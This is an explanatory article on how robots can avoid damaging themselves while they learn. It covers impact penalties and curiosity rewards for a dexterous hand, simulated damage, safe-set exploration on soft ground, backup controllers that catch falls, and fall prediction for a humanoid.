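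The main objection to the word "pain" is that it normally means more than detecting harm. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* defines pain as including unpleasant emotional and cognitive experiences, yet its full title describes the device as mimicking a sense of pain. A circuit that counts pulses and moves an arm reproduces only the detection and the reaction. Biologists use a narrower word, nociception, for the detection of harmful stimuli, which fits these devices better but is little known outside the field.

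Press coverage of the Hong Kong skin shows this confusion. The Debrief's headline refers to robots with feelings. BGR explains that robots can't feel pain, but also writes that the skin could make a robot feel aware of what pain would be like. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) calls the skin a new standard for "empathetic" robotics, although the reflex it describes responds to intense or persistent pressure.

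Describing these signals as pain can also affect how engineers set thresholds. Calibrating a threshold against human pain makes sense if the aim is to imitate people or avoid hurting them. To protect the robot itself, an engineer needs to know the load at which its casing, cables and gears start to fail.

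## A robot hand that learns to touch gently

A reflex cuts a hard contact short, but it doesn't teach the robot to avoid the next one. Researchers can also include the measured force in the reward, so that the robot learns to make gentler contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) tried this at DeepMind with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The hand has five fingers, moved by 20 motors that pull on tendons, which makes it prone to wear.

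A penalty for hard contact stopped the hand from touching anything. The researchers solved this by making the robot curious about the penalty.

### A penalty for sudden force

The simplest way to keep a robot gentle is to limit its motor torque. But hammering a nail or turning a lever takes a brief burst of force, so the limit has to allow that much force, and the robot can then use it at any time. Limiting the total force requires knowing in advance how much the task needs. Penalizing force during training lets the robot learn for itself how to balance being gentle with completing the task.

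Huang and colleagues penalize impact, which they define as the increase in force on a fingertip from one time step to the next, a twentieth of a second later:

m = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

A finger that takes several seconds to build up to 20 newtons makes only small impacts. One that gets there in a fraction of a second makes a large one. The penalty for each fingertip is

r = −(1 − a(m)) m, with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))

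Here a(m) is how acceptable an impact is. It is close to 1 for a light touch, one half at 2 newtons and close to 0 for a hard blow. Ideally it would reflect the probability of damage, but the researchers had too little data on damage to estimate that, so they chose the curve by hand.

### When doing nothing wins

In the main task, pressing a block with more than 5 newtons earns the hand a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. If the force jumps to 5.5 newtons in one step, the penalty is 5.49. If it rises in eleven steps of half a newton, the penalties add up to 0.26, and the press takes about half a second.

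Suppose an engineer multiplies the penalty by a weight w. Ignoring discounting, the total rewards are:

| Weight w | Sudden press | Gradual press | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1 | −4.49 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | −20.98 | −0.04 | 0 |

Once the weight exceeds about 3.8, doing nothing is the best of the three. An even slower press, such as one with steps of a tenth of a newton, would raise that limit to about 9.

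Huang and colleagues added the penalty without a weight, which is equivalent to a weight of 1. The gradual press is then the best choice, but their simulated hand still learned to avoid contact. Early in training, most of the hand's contacts are clumsy, so it collects many penalties before it first earns the task reward. If the hand made only the two kinds of press in the table, at least 86% would have to be gradual for pressing to beat doing nothing on average. The hand gets stuck in a local optimum, where every small change to its behaviour lowers the reward even though a much better policy exists.

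### Curiosity about the penalty

Curiosity can give the robot a reason to touch things again. Huang and colleagues first tried a general curiosity reward. Five neural networks predicted the hand's next joint angles, joint speeds and touch readings, and the robot earned a reward when their predictions had given the actual outcome a low probability. But a hand can also earn this reward by moving its fingers in the air, and a similar reward had led the iCub back to its shoulder limits.

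They then had the networks predict only the impact penalty. If P is the size of the penalty and S is how much it surprised the networks (the negative logarithm of the probability density they gave it), the bonus is

b(P) (S + P), with b(P) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(P − c)))

The robot receives the bonus only when there is a penalty, so it earns nothing for avoiding contact. Adding the penalty itself, −P, gives the combined reward for a contact:

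b(P) S − (1 − b(P)) P

For a light touch, b is close to 1 and the robot mostly receives the reward for surprise. For a hard blow, b is close to 0 and it mostly receives the penalty. The constant c sets where the change happens. With c at 1.5, the value used on the real hand, and a surprise of 2 in every case, the rewards are:

| Impact (newtons) | Penalty alone | Penalty and curiosity combined |
|---|---|---|
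| 0.5 | −0.02 | 1.90 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 1.87 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.19 |
| 3 | −2.64 | −2.21 |
| 5.5 | −5.49 | −5.49 |

Light touches now earn a net reward, while hard ones are penalized almost as much as before. Without the factor b, the reward for surprise could have outweighed the penalty for a hard blow as long as that penalty was unexpected. The robot needs to learn the exact penalty for a light touch, but for a hard blow it only needs to learn that the penalty is large.

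As the predictions improve, S shrinks and the bonus fades. Ideally the robot has found the task reward by then. A higher c makes the task easier to learn but allows harder impacts.

### Results in simulation

The researchers first let the simulated hand explore without a task. With general curiosity and no penalty, the hardest impact in each attempt was typically between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty brought this below about 5 newtons with either kind of curiosity. The hand kept touching the block gently with curiosity about the penalty, but with general curiosity it mostly tried new finger positions and touched little.

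They then trained the hand to press the block, with five runs per method. With the task reward alone, the hand learned quickly but struck the block hard. With the penalty added, it failed to learn the task, and adding general curiosity did not help. An established method called the Intrinsic Curiosity Module also failed. With curiosity about the penalty, the hand learned as fast as it had without any penalty.

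In a harder version, the block "broke" if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it subtracted 0.5 from the reward and ended the attempt, while success added 5, so touching the block was worthwhile even if only one attempt in ten succeeded. But with the task reward alone, the hand broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid it. A mild punishment for failure can therefore make a robot too cautious, even without an impact penalty. Curiosity about the impact penalty again worked best.

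### Results on the real hand

Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on a real Shadow Hand, which pressed a foam block mounted on a force sensor. They trained each method three times, for 25,000 steps each time. The curiosity reward started only after 8,000 steps, to give the networks time to learn, so the hand had the penalty but no curiosity reward for nearly a third of the training.

The methods ranked the same as in simulation. Curiosity about the penalty led to faster learning and gentler impacts, and it was the most consistent method on the fragile block. A hand that moved at random and one trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module sometimes hit the block, often with more than 5 newtons of force, but neither reliably solved the task.

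These results show that the method can work on hardware, but they provide little evidence that it makes a hand last longer. The researchers did not measure wear on the tendons or count repairs. The paper shows the impacts on the real hand only as a histogram, and only for successful attempts, so the hardest impacts during learning may be missing. The fingertip sensors measured pressure, which the researchers rescaled to match the simulated forces, so the figures in newtons are approximate.

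The penalty also covers only impacts to the fingertips. A finger that keeps pushing at 20 newtons makes no further impacts, so it incurs no further penalty while its motor heats up. A knuckle that hits the table also goes unpenalized, because the sensors are on the fingertips. Huang and colleagues suggest penalizing total force or motor torque in future work.

### Keeping the penalty in proportion

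In a follow-up, *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of penalty to train a simulated Shadow Hand to press a block and turn a dial. They tried many different weights on the penalty. When the preference for avoiding impacts was very strong, the policy commanded no movement. On the pressing task, learners with fixed weights tended to quickly learn either the task or gentleness, but not both.

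They replaced the weights with a limit on how much each goal can change the policy in one update. For each goal k, the software calculates how the policy would change if that goal were the only one:

qₖ(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Qₖ(s, a) / ηₖ)

π(a|s) is the current probability of action a in state s, and Qₖ is the long-run reward expected for goal k. The software sets ηₖ so that qₖ stays within the chosen distance of π, and then fits a single new policy to the results for all the goals. If someone multiplies the penalty by ten, Qₖ and ηₖ both grow tenfold and the result stays the same. When the researchers did this to the energy penalty of a simulated running humanoid, the learner with fixed weights no longer earned a high task reward, but theirs did. The engineer still has to choose the limits, though, and too high a limit for the penalty produces a motionless robot again.

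On a real arm, their method improved at inserting a peg while reducing the force on the wrist. They trained only one policy per setting, so this is weak evidence. To protect the arm, they relied on a separate rule rather than the penalty. The rule ended any attempt in which the wrist force exceeded 15 newtons sideways or 5 newtons vertically.

A penalty can also apply only to force above a limit. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses such a penalty and gives the policy the limit as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. After training in simulation, the policies inserted a peg with a real arm in 84% of trials, compared with 64% or 71% without the penalty, depending on the arm's stiffness. At the lower stiffness, the penalty reduced the average force from 6.9 to 5.5 newtons, but the peak was slightly higher, at 12.8 newtons instead of 11.9.

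If the force limit is too low, the robot can't complete tasks that need more force, such as closing a snap-fit connector. Noseworthy and colleagues start at 7.5 newtons and raise the limit each time an attempt runs out of time. This is a sensible way to keep the robot from being too cautious, because it uses more force only after a gentler attempt has failed.

In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot also loses reward for pressing too lightly. During contact, it loses 0.02 for every newton its force differs from a target, plus another 0.02 for every newton above the limit. It also loses reward if it then breaks contact.

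Another solution is to start with a policy that already makes contact. In *DexSkin* (2025), a real robot learned from demonstrations to pick up blueberries, but it crushed them. It then learned small corrections that reduced forces above a threshold. *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects* (Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with practice on rigid stand-ins before moving on to soft objects. It also used a penalty that reduced the stress on fragile objects by 36.5% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both projects aimed to protect the object rather than the robot.

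Researchers are still working on curiosity about touch. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that learned to grasp objects without any task reward because its curiosity focused on touch. *ContactExplorer* (2026) argues that a gentleness signal for the whole hand is too coarse to teach the varied contacts that skilled fingers make, so it rewards new combinations of finger and object region instead.

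### A simulator that calculates damage

Huang and colleagues had to guess how harmful an impact was. *OopsieVerse*, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin released in June 2026, calculates damage in simulation and subtracts it from the reward. Every part of an object or robot starts with a health of 100, and an object is only as healthy as its most damaged part. At each time step, mechanical damage reduces a part's health by

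d = Λ max(αF₁ + βF₂ − E, 0)

F₁ is the contact force in line with the part's acceleration, as in a collision, and F₂ is the remaining contact force, as in a squeeze. E is the load the part can take without harm, Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that, and α and β set how much each kind of force counts. Similar formulas cover extreme temperatures and contact with liquid.

In one experiment, a simulated robot learned from scratch to put a plate on a counter. When trained with the damage penalty, it did so safely in more than 80% of trials. A robot trained with only the task reward almost never did. That reward depended mainly on how close the plate was to its target, so the robot learned to drop the plate, which was the fastest way to close the distance. The result shows that a damage penalty can correct a reward that encourages rough handling, but not that this penalty works better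 than other safety methods.

This task also provides little evidence about self-damage. The simulator does track the robot's health, but the benchmark lists only impact damage to the plate for this task. Wiping a counter is a more relevant task because the expected damage is to the robot itself, from pressing too hard. A policy trained on unfiltered human demonstrations wiped the counter every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe. Removing the damaging parts of the demonstrations made the policy substantially safer, without a penalty in the reward.

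The settings for the robot also make it almost immune to collisions. With α at 0.01, β at 1 and E at 70 newtons, a squeeze of 100 newtons takes 6 points of health per time step, which would destroy the part in 17 steps. A blow of 100 newtons exactly in line with the acceleration counts as only 1 newton, and such a blow would have to exceed 7,000 newtons to do any damage. Users can change these numbers, and should do so to protect a robot as delicate as the Shadow Hand.

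The penalty was less effective for a robot that had learned from demonstrations to put a cereal box on a shelf next to fragile objects. Its rate of safe completion rose from 13% to 33%. In a test with a real arm, the robot caused visible harm, such as toppling a bottle or spilling water on a laptop, in 15% of trials instead of 75%. This result isn't evidence for the penalty, because the arm's policy came from filtered demonstrations.

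### Harm comes before the lesson

A penalty has no effect until the robot has done some harm, in reality or in simulation. The Shadow Hand had to knock into the block before its networks could predict the penalty for doing so. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a learner that records where it has incurred high penalties and adds an extra penalty for returning there, which can prevent repeated mistakes but not the first one.

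That is acceptable for the small impacts that Huang and colleagues wanted to reduce, because no single impact matters much, but it doesn't help if the first bad movement snaps a tendon. A robot can make its early mistakes in simulation without physical damage, but OopsieVerse models heat from a fire, not from the robot's own motors, and it doesn't measure gear wear.

A penalty also discourages hard impacts without forbidding them. If pressing the block earned 10 instead of 1, even the sudden jump to 5.5 newtons would leave the hand with a net reward of about 4.5. Huang and colleagues intended this, since some tasks justify a hard impact. But the size of the task reward, which an engineer may have chosen for other reasons, then also determines how much damage the robot will accept.

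## Robots that explore only where they expect to be safe

A robot can avoid some of the early damage that a penalty permits by predicting the result of each movement before making it, and skipping any movement whose predicted result is bad or too uncertain. The states or actions it has reason to believe are harmless form its safe set. The robot explores within this set and uses its own measurements to enlarge it, whereas the iCub's constraint layer needed someone to model the obstacles beforehand.

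### Judging ground by feel

NASA's Mars rover Spirit got stuck in ground that looked harmless but had weak layers underneath. *Proprioceptive Safe Active Navigation and Exploration for Planetary Environments* (Jiang, Qian and Liu, 2026) describes PSANE, a method for a legged robot that judges such ground with its legs. When a leg pushes into the soil, the robot measures how the force rises with depth. From this it estimates how firm the soil is and how much it would slip there. A slip ratio of 0 means no slip, and a ratio of 1 means the legs move but the robot stays in place.

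Getting stuck doesn't break a robot, but on another planet nobody can pull it out. The same mathematics would work for motor temperature or joint load, as long as a sensor can measure it.

A leg tests only the spot it touches. The software estimates the rest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places are similar. For every place, the model gives a mean, its best estimate, and an uncertainty, the standard deviation of that estimate. The uncertainty is close to zero where the robot has measured and grows with distance from those spots.

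If a high score means safe, a place joins the safe set only if

mean − β × uncertainty ≥ threshold

where β sets how cautious the robot is. With a threshold of 0 and β at 2, a place with a mean of 4 passes if its uncertainty is 1.5, because 4 − 3 = 1. It fails if the uncertainty is 2.5, because 4 − 5 = −1. The estimate is the same in both cases, but in the second the robot knows too little to rely on it.

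High slip is bad, so PSANE adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The worst-case slip is the mean plus 1.73 times the uncertainty, and it has to stay at or below 0.5. The table shows what a single measurement of 0.1 would imply with PSANE's settings, if the model expected no slip to begin with:

| Distance from the measured spot | Mean slip | Uncertainty | Worst-case slip |
|---|---|---|---|
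| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 metres | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 metres | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 metres | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The predicted mean becomes more favorable farther from the robot's data, because the model returns to its initial guess there. A robot that relied on the mean alone would prefer the ground it knew least about.

The safe set grows outward from places already in it. Jiang and colleagues assume that slip changes by no more than 2 per metre, so if a safe place has a worst-case slip of u, everything within (0.5 − u)/2 metres of it is also safe. For the measured spot in the table, that distance is 19 centimetres. The robot then picks a point on the edge of the set that is near the goal and likely to add new ground to the set, walks there and measures again.

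In simulations that used soil properties measured on artificial moon dust, a robot that walked straight to its goal got stuck every time. A second robot stayed in the safe set but did not try to enlarge it. It often stalled at the edge, and reached the goal in two of three trials in one landscape and none in the other. A robot using PSANE reached the goal in all six trials without entering ground above the limit.

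PSANE explored for 1,000 seconds without a goal and certified about 67% of the ground that was actually safe. It skipped one safe area because it predicted fairly high risk and little expansion there. Jiang and colleagues took the limit of 2 per metre from the simulator's true map, which a robot on Mars would not have.

### A backup controller for falls

Exact calculations with a Gaussian process take about eight times as long when the number of measurements doubles. That is manageable for a map of a small field, but a robot learning to walk may need millions of steps. *SafeExplorer* uses a simpler safe region, which an engineer defines by hand, and a backup controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves that region.

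The researchers tested this on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a flat plane, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. The handover depends on the height and tilt of the body. For the Go1, the software calculates

D = √((z − 0.3)² + roll² + pitch²)

where z is the body's height in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. If D exceeds a limit d, the backup controls the robot until D is within the limit again. At the start of training, d is 0.05, so a tilt of 3 degrees is enough for a handover. It rises steadily to 0.20, or about 11 degrees. The robot counts as fallen if it tilts more than 60 degrees or if its height leaves the range from 0.22 to 0.65 metres.

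The backup is itself a learned policy. The researchers trained it beforehand to stand upright from random postures.

### Learning from actions the learner did not choose

The learner uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. This calculation assumes that the learner chose the actions. Suppose the Go1 leans too far and the backup prevents a fall by stepping quickly sideways. If the software records the action the learner would have taken, the learner gets credit for a movement that never happened. If the software records the sidestep as the learner's choice, the update is also wrong, because the learner might almost never choose that step. The same problem occurs when a person interrupts a robot.

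The textbook correction weights each action by how likely the learner was to choose it, divided by how likely the backup was to choose it. This doesn't work here because the backup always takes the same action in a given state, so there is no probability density to divide by.

*SafeExplorer* drops the backup's actions from the update and keeps their consequences:

∇J = E[R Σ 1(sₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

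J is the expected total reward with the backup in place, and ∇ is its rate of change as the learner's parameters change. R is the total reward of one attempt, π(aₜ|sₜ) is the learner's probability of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and 1(sₜ) is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside. If an attempt has ten steps and the backup controls three, the sum has seven terms, but R covers all ten steps, so the learner can still learn that the backup takes over when it leans too far.

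This formula is exact because the probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the learner's choices, the backup's choices and the physical outcomes, and changing the learner's parameters affects only the probabilities of the learner's choices. The full training program adds PPO's usual approximations.

During training, the robot earns no reward while the backup is in control, which discourages rescues. On the Ant, an average rescue lasts 159 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that comes after such a rescue counts for only a fifth of its value.

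The learner also imitates the backup, but only in rescues that succeeded. This helped most on the Ant, whose backup often failed. The robot reached the target reward in all ten training runs, compared with at most two for versions without this filter.

The formula improves the robot's performance with the backup present, so the learner may come to depend on the backup. At the end of training, the backup still controlled the Go1 for about 5% of its steps.

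### When the rescue fails

The researchers replayed the handovers from one training run per robot to measure how often the backup failed to prevent a fall. The fall counts for PPO and *SafeExplorer* are averages over ten runs. All the runs on a robot shared one backup, so the number of falls while training the backup is a single count rather than an average.

| Robot | Falls with ordinary PPO | Falls with *SafeExplorer* | Falls while training the backup | Failed rescues |
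|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 0.21% |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 8.72% |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | at most 2.96% |

*SafeExplorer* reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21, not counting falls during the backup's own training. If all the falls in the fourth column are counted toward a single training run, the factors shrink to 21, 2 and 2.8. However, several runs can share one backup, and an engineer could train it in simulation. The Go1's training corresponds to about 44 hours on a real robot, with a fall roughly every three minutes, so the remaining falls would still be a serious problem for hardware.

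A rescue can fail because the handover came too late or because the backup is weak, and the percentages don't show which. The Ant's backup is probably weak, since its training penalized strong motor commands, which a falling robot needs.

Experiments with another simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D, show why a backup must be tested before it is used. The researchers first measured how often each backup could save a robot that was about to fall. One that succeeded 97% of the time cut falls during training from about 38,000 to 9,600, though the robot also earned a quarter less reward. Two others, which succeeded 72% and 58% of the time, led to more than 115,000 falls, about three times as many as with no backup. These backups took over early and kept letting the robot fall, so it hardly learned to walk.

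An unsuitable rule for handing control to the backup caused a different failure. In 61% of the falls under the original rule, the backup had never taken over during that attempt. The rule combined height and tilt into one number, and a walker could collapse straight down without that number becoming large enough to trigger the backup.

The Go1's rule appears to have the same gap. The robot counts as fallen when its body sinks 8 centimetres below normal, but by the end of training a level body would have to sink 20 centimetres to trigger the backup. From about a fifth of the way through training, a Go1 that sinks without tilting would count as fallen before the backup was triggered.

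### An average limit and a limit at every step

Engineers can also put the safety requirement into the learning problem. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost cₜ as well as a reward rₜ, and the aim is to

maximize E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over many attempts, γ is the discount factor and d is now the highest acceptable expected cost. Keeping cost separate from reward prevents a large task reward from offsetting extra damage, which can happen with a penalty.

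This limit is much weaker than a requirement that no step does harm. If a fall has a cost of 1 and d is 0.05, then without discounting the limit allows an average of one fall in 20 attempts, or 500 in 10,000. Because the limit applies only to the average, it also allows harm to be concentrated in a few attempts. A hundred attempts with a cost of 0.05 each satisfy it, and so do 99 harmless attempts and one with a cost of 5.

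An expected-cost limit suits gradual damage. An engineer could use the gear-fatigue formula from Leo as the cost and allow a thousandth of a gear per attempt, knowing that 1,000 attempts might use up the gear. It does not suit a cable that snaps the first time the robot overloads it. That calls for a limit on every single step:

q(sₜ) ≤ q_max for every t

where q(sₜ) is the danger in state sₜ, such as the tension in the cable.

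*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a limit of this kind for robots whose movements have partly random results, such as a rover that skids. A state joins the safe set only if it is below the limit, the robot can reach it without leaving safe states, and the robot can return to where it started. The method learns q with a Gaussian process, so safety is probable, not certain. It must also be given the odds of each possible skid in advance. The researchers tested it in simulation and demonstrated it on a real robot arm handling unknown objects.

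Many algorithms for constrained learning meet their limit only once training is over, if at all. *SafeExplorer* compares its method with two of them, both with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. With one, constrained policy optimization, the Go1 robot was still falling in nearly every attempt (0.96 falls per attempt) at the end of training. Over all of training, it fell more than twice as often as with ordinary PPO, which has no limit.

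### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, try to keep the expected cost under the limit throughout training. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a policy that is cautious but not very good, which might come from a simulator or from old recordings. This policy prior is also the backup. The learner may take its next action only if

cost so far + γᵗQ < d

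where Q is a deliberately high estimate of what it will cost to take that action and then follow the cautious policy. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and discounting is negligible. If Q is 5, the learner goes ahead. If Q is 7, the cautious policy takes over.

To calculate Q, the software trains several neural networks to predict the effects of the robot's actions. Where their predictions differ, it adds a penalty to the calculation, so the cautious policy takes over earlier in unfamiliar situations.

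The learner practises inside these predictions. A practice attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would step in, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have gone on to collect, so it gains by staying in control only if it can do better. This also avoids the bias that *SafeExplorer* has to correct, because no practice attempt contains the cautious policy's actions. The networks can still learn from everything the real robot does, since the physics are the same whichever policy chose the action. A bonus encourages the learner to visit uncertain situations, which improves the predictions and lets it stay in control for longer.

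Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. Here δ is the accepted risk of failure, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel used the letter for the chance of success. The proof also shows that the average gap between SOOPER and the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. It rests on several assumptions:

- The cautious policy keeps within the limit under every version of the physics that the robot considers possible.
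- The true physics are among those versions.
- The engineer knows how sharply the physics, the reward and the cost can change.
- Random disturbances follow a normal distribution.

On hardware, SOOPER trained a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simple physics simulator. In five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and always stayed within the cost limit. This is good evidence that the method can work on a real machine, although the neural networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

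Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a race car, in three separate runs. Their method samples several possible versions of the physics and accepts a policy only if it stays within a safety limit in all of them. Here the limit was on the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle, so it could allow some light bumps. The car improved and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

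Neither method guarantees safety at every step, and both need someone to return the robot to a starting position between attempts.

### A safe start and an honest uncertainty

All these guarantees depend on where the robot begins. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. PSANE begins with three measurements on ground already known to be firm. If the starting set contained a mistake, the robot could damage itself on its first move, before the method had any data.

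The uncertainty bounds also have to be wide enough to contain the true value. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine SafeOpt, an influential algorithm that tunes a controller's settings within a safe set. Its safety proof requires β, which scales the width of the bounds, to be calculated from a formula. As far as the researchers know, every earlier implementation had instead used a convenient constant, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the full account of this work, reports that with β at 2 the algorithm tried unsafe settings even in fairly easy numerical tests.

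One version of the formula, which Vignola and colleagues use, is

β = B + √(2(G + 1 + ln(m/δ)))

G measures how much the data can reveal, m is the number of quantities to predict, and B is a limit on how strongly the unknown function varies. For one quantity and a 1% risk of failure, β is at least 3.35, even if B and G are zero. The place with a mean of 4 and an uncertainty of 1.5 passed when β was 2, but it fails when β is 3.35, because 4 − 3.35 × 1.5 is about −1.0.

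Newer formulas give ranges only slightly wider than the usual constants do, so using them need not make a robot much more cautious. But they still need B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently cannot derive it from what they normally know about a machine. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that the robot explores too little if B is too high, and that exploration may be unsafe if B is too low. Both *PACSBO* and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate B from data, and the later paper proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

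Fiedler and colleagues suggest relying on a maximum slope instead, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or a detailed simulation. Suppose a setting has a measured safety margin of 4, the measurement is off by at most 0.5, and the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of the setting. The true margin is then at least 3.5, so every setting within 0.35 units of this one is safe. The engineer can check each of these numbers, and β no longer affects safety.

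PSANE combines the two approaches. It uses a maximum slope, and it also calculates a worst-case slip that depends on a parameter, β, which Jiang and colleagues chose themselves. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the true slip at any one place has about a 4% chance of exceeding this worst case.

### Better behaviour beyond an unsafe gap

A safe set that grows in small increments cannot cross a dangerous region. Suppose a robot starts at one step per second and gradually tries faster gaits. Its best gait is 2.5 steps per second, but between 1.8 and 2.2 its frame resonates and strains the gears. SafeOpt would approach 1.8 and stop. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that the algorithm comes close to the best setting it can reach safely from its start, which in this example is a slow walk. Similarly, a band of soft sand would keep PSANE from reaching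 firm ground on the other side.

Vignola and colleagues point out that a smaller safety margin can sometimes join two safe regions that a larger one keeps apart. This would not help in the example, because the resonance really is harmful.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses a backup controller to test settings that a robot can't reach by safe exploration alone. The robot first explores the settings it can reach safely and learns from which states, such as joint angles and speeds, they can bring it back to safety. It then tries a setting outside this set. If its state comes to the edge of the region from which it can recover, the robot switches to a known safe setting.

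The walking robot could therefore switch straight to 2.5 steps per second and return to its slow gait if it began to shake. GoSafe is proven to eventually find the best safe setting overall, with a high probability of no failures. Baumann and colleagues tested it on a real Furuta pendulum, which swings from a motor-driven rotating arm. But the backup only works if the danger builds up slowly enough for it to act. It may have time to stop a vibration that takes several steps to become harmful, but not to save a cable that snaps on the first movement.

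### Old measurements of a worn body

The proofs also assume that the robot doesn't change while it learns. PSANE keeps a range of plausible slip values for each place and narrows it by keeping only the values that agree with both old and new data, so the range can never widen. This is efficient if nothing changes, but as the robot's feet wear smooth and its gears develop play, the true slip may move outside the range.

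Suppose early measurements put the slip at one spot between 0.2 and 0.3. The feet then wear down, and the true slip rises to 0.6. The robot still treats the spot as safe until it steps there again. The new data might then give a range of 0.55 to 0.65, which doesn't overlap the old one, so the calculation has no valid answer.

GoSafe narrows its ranges in the same way and never removes a setting from its safe set. The theory behind both SOOPER and the method by Vignola and colleagues also combines all past ranges. A robot that used one of these methods for weeks could therefore be most confident about the movements it measured longest ago.

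An engineer could let the uncertainty grow again with time or with the load on the joints, so that old measurements gradually count for less. The safe set would then shrink unless the robot kept repeating movements it had already tested, and each repetition would wear its body a little more.

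## A humanoid that learns how to fall

Backup controllers sometimes fail to keep a robot upright. Leo's designer padded it for thousands of falls, but most humanoids have no padding, and a single bad fall can break their cameras, hands or motors. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce the damage from falls that can't be prevented.

The robot is the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints. While it walks, a small neural network detects signs of a fall. When the network predicts that the robot cannot recover, it switches control to a separate falling policy. Both use only the joint encoders and the inertial unit, with no force sensors or cameras. All of the G1's training in how to fall took place in simulation, so it did not damage the robot.

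### Labelling the moments before a fall

To collect examples, the researchers disturbed a simulated G1 as it walked. They pushed it, made its feet slip, put obstacles in its path, added sensor noise, delayed its commands and changed its balance and joint stiffness. Each of the 81,920 runs included one to three of these problems.

The predictor needs examples of safe and falling moments, but no single moment separates a stumble from a fall. Meng and colleagues therefore divided each run into three phases. If the robot hits the ground at time T, the phases are:

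- **Safe:** from the start until 2T/3.
- **Ambiguous:** from 2T/3 until shortly before the impact.
- **Falling:** the last fraction of a second, such as 0.2 seconds.

The network does not train on the ambiguous phase. If the robot hits the ground after 3 seconds, the first 2 seconds count as safe and the last 0.2 as falling, and training skips the 0.8 seconds between them.

The table shows how the labelling affects the predictor. The false-alarm rate is the share of stable states that the predictor classifies as falling. The warning time runs from the first alarm to impact. The last column is calculated from the false-alarm rate, for a predictor that takes 50 readings a second.

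| Ambiguous phase | Falling phase | False-alarm rate | Warning time | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Last third of the run | 4.1% | 1.22 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| None | Last 0.2 seconds | 0.35% | 0.18 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Skipped | Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 0.29 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Skipped | Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.41 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Skipped | Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 0.70 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

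With a 0.2-second falling phase, leaving the ambiguous phase out of training more than doubled the warning time and reduced false alarms. The network can give a warning before the falling phase starts because it was never trained to classify ambiguous moments as safe.

Meng and colleagues' main result is a warning of 0.41 seconds at a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. They report this for a falling phase of 0.1 seconds in the text, but for 0.2 seconds in their table.

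### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm triggers the falling policy, which drops a robot that could have kept walking. At 50 readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.06% amounts to 0.03 false alarms per second, or 108 an hour, which would make the robot useless.

The true false-alarm rate in ordinary walking is probably much lower. Wrong readings are likely to come in quick succession, so 108 of them might belong to only a few incidents. The test data also come from runs in which the researchers deliberately disturbed the robot. Those runs end in falls, so some of the "false" alarms may be correct warnings that came early.

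The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers pushed the real robot gently enough for it to recover. They do not report how many pushes they tried. If false alarms occur at random, it would take about three hours of walking without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once an hour.

An engineer could require two alarms in a row before the falling policy takes over, which would shorten the warning by 0.02 seconds. False takeovers would then happen about once every 15 hours if the errors were independent, and more often if wrong readings came in quick succession.

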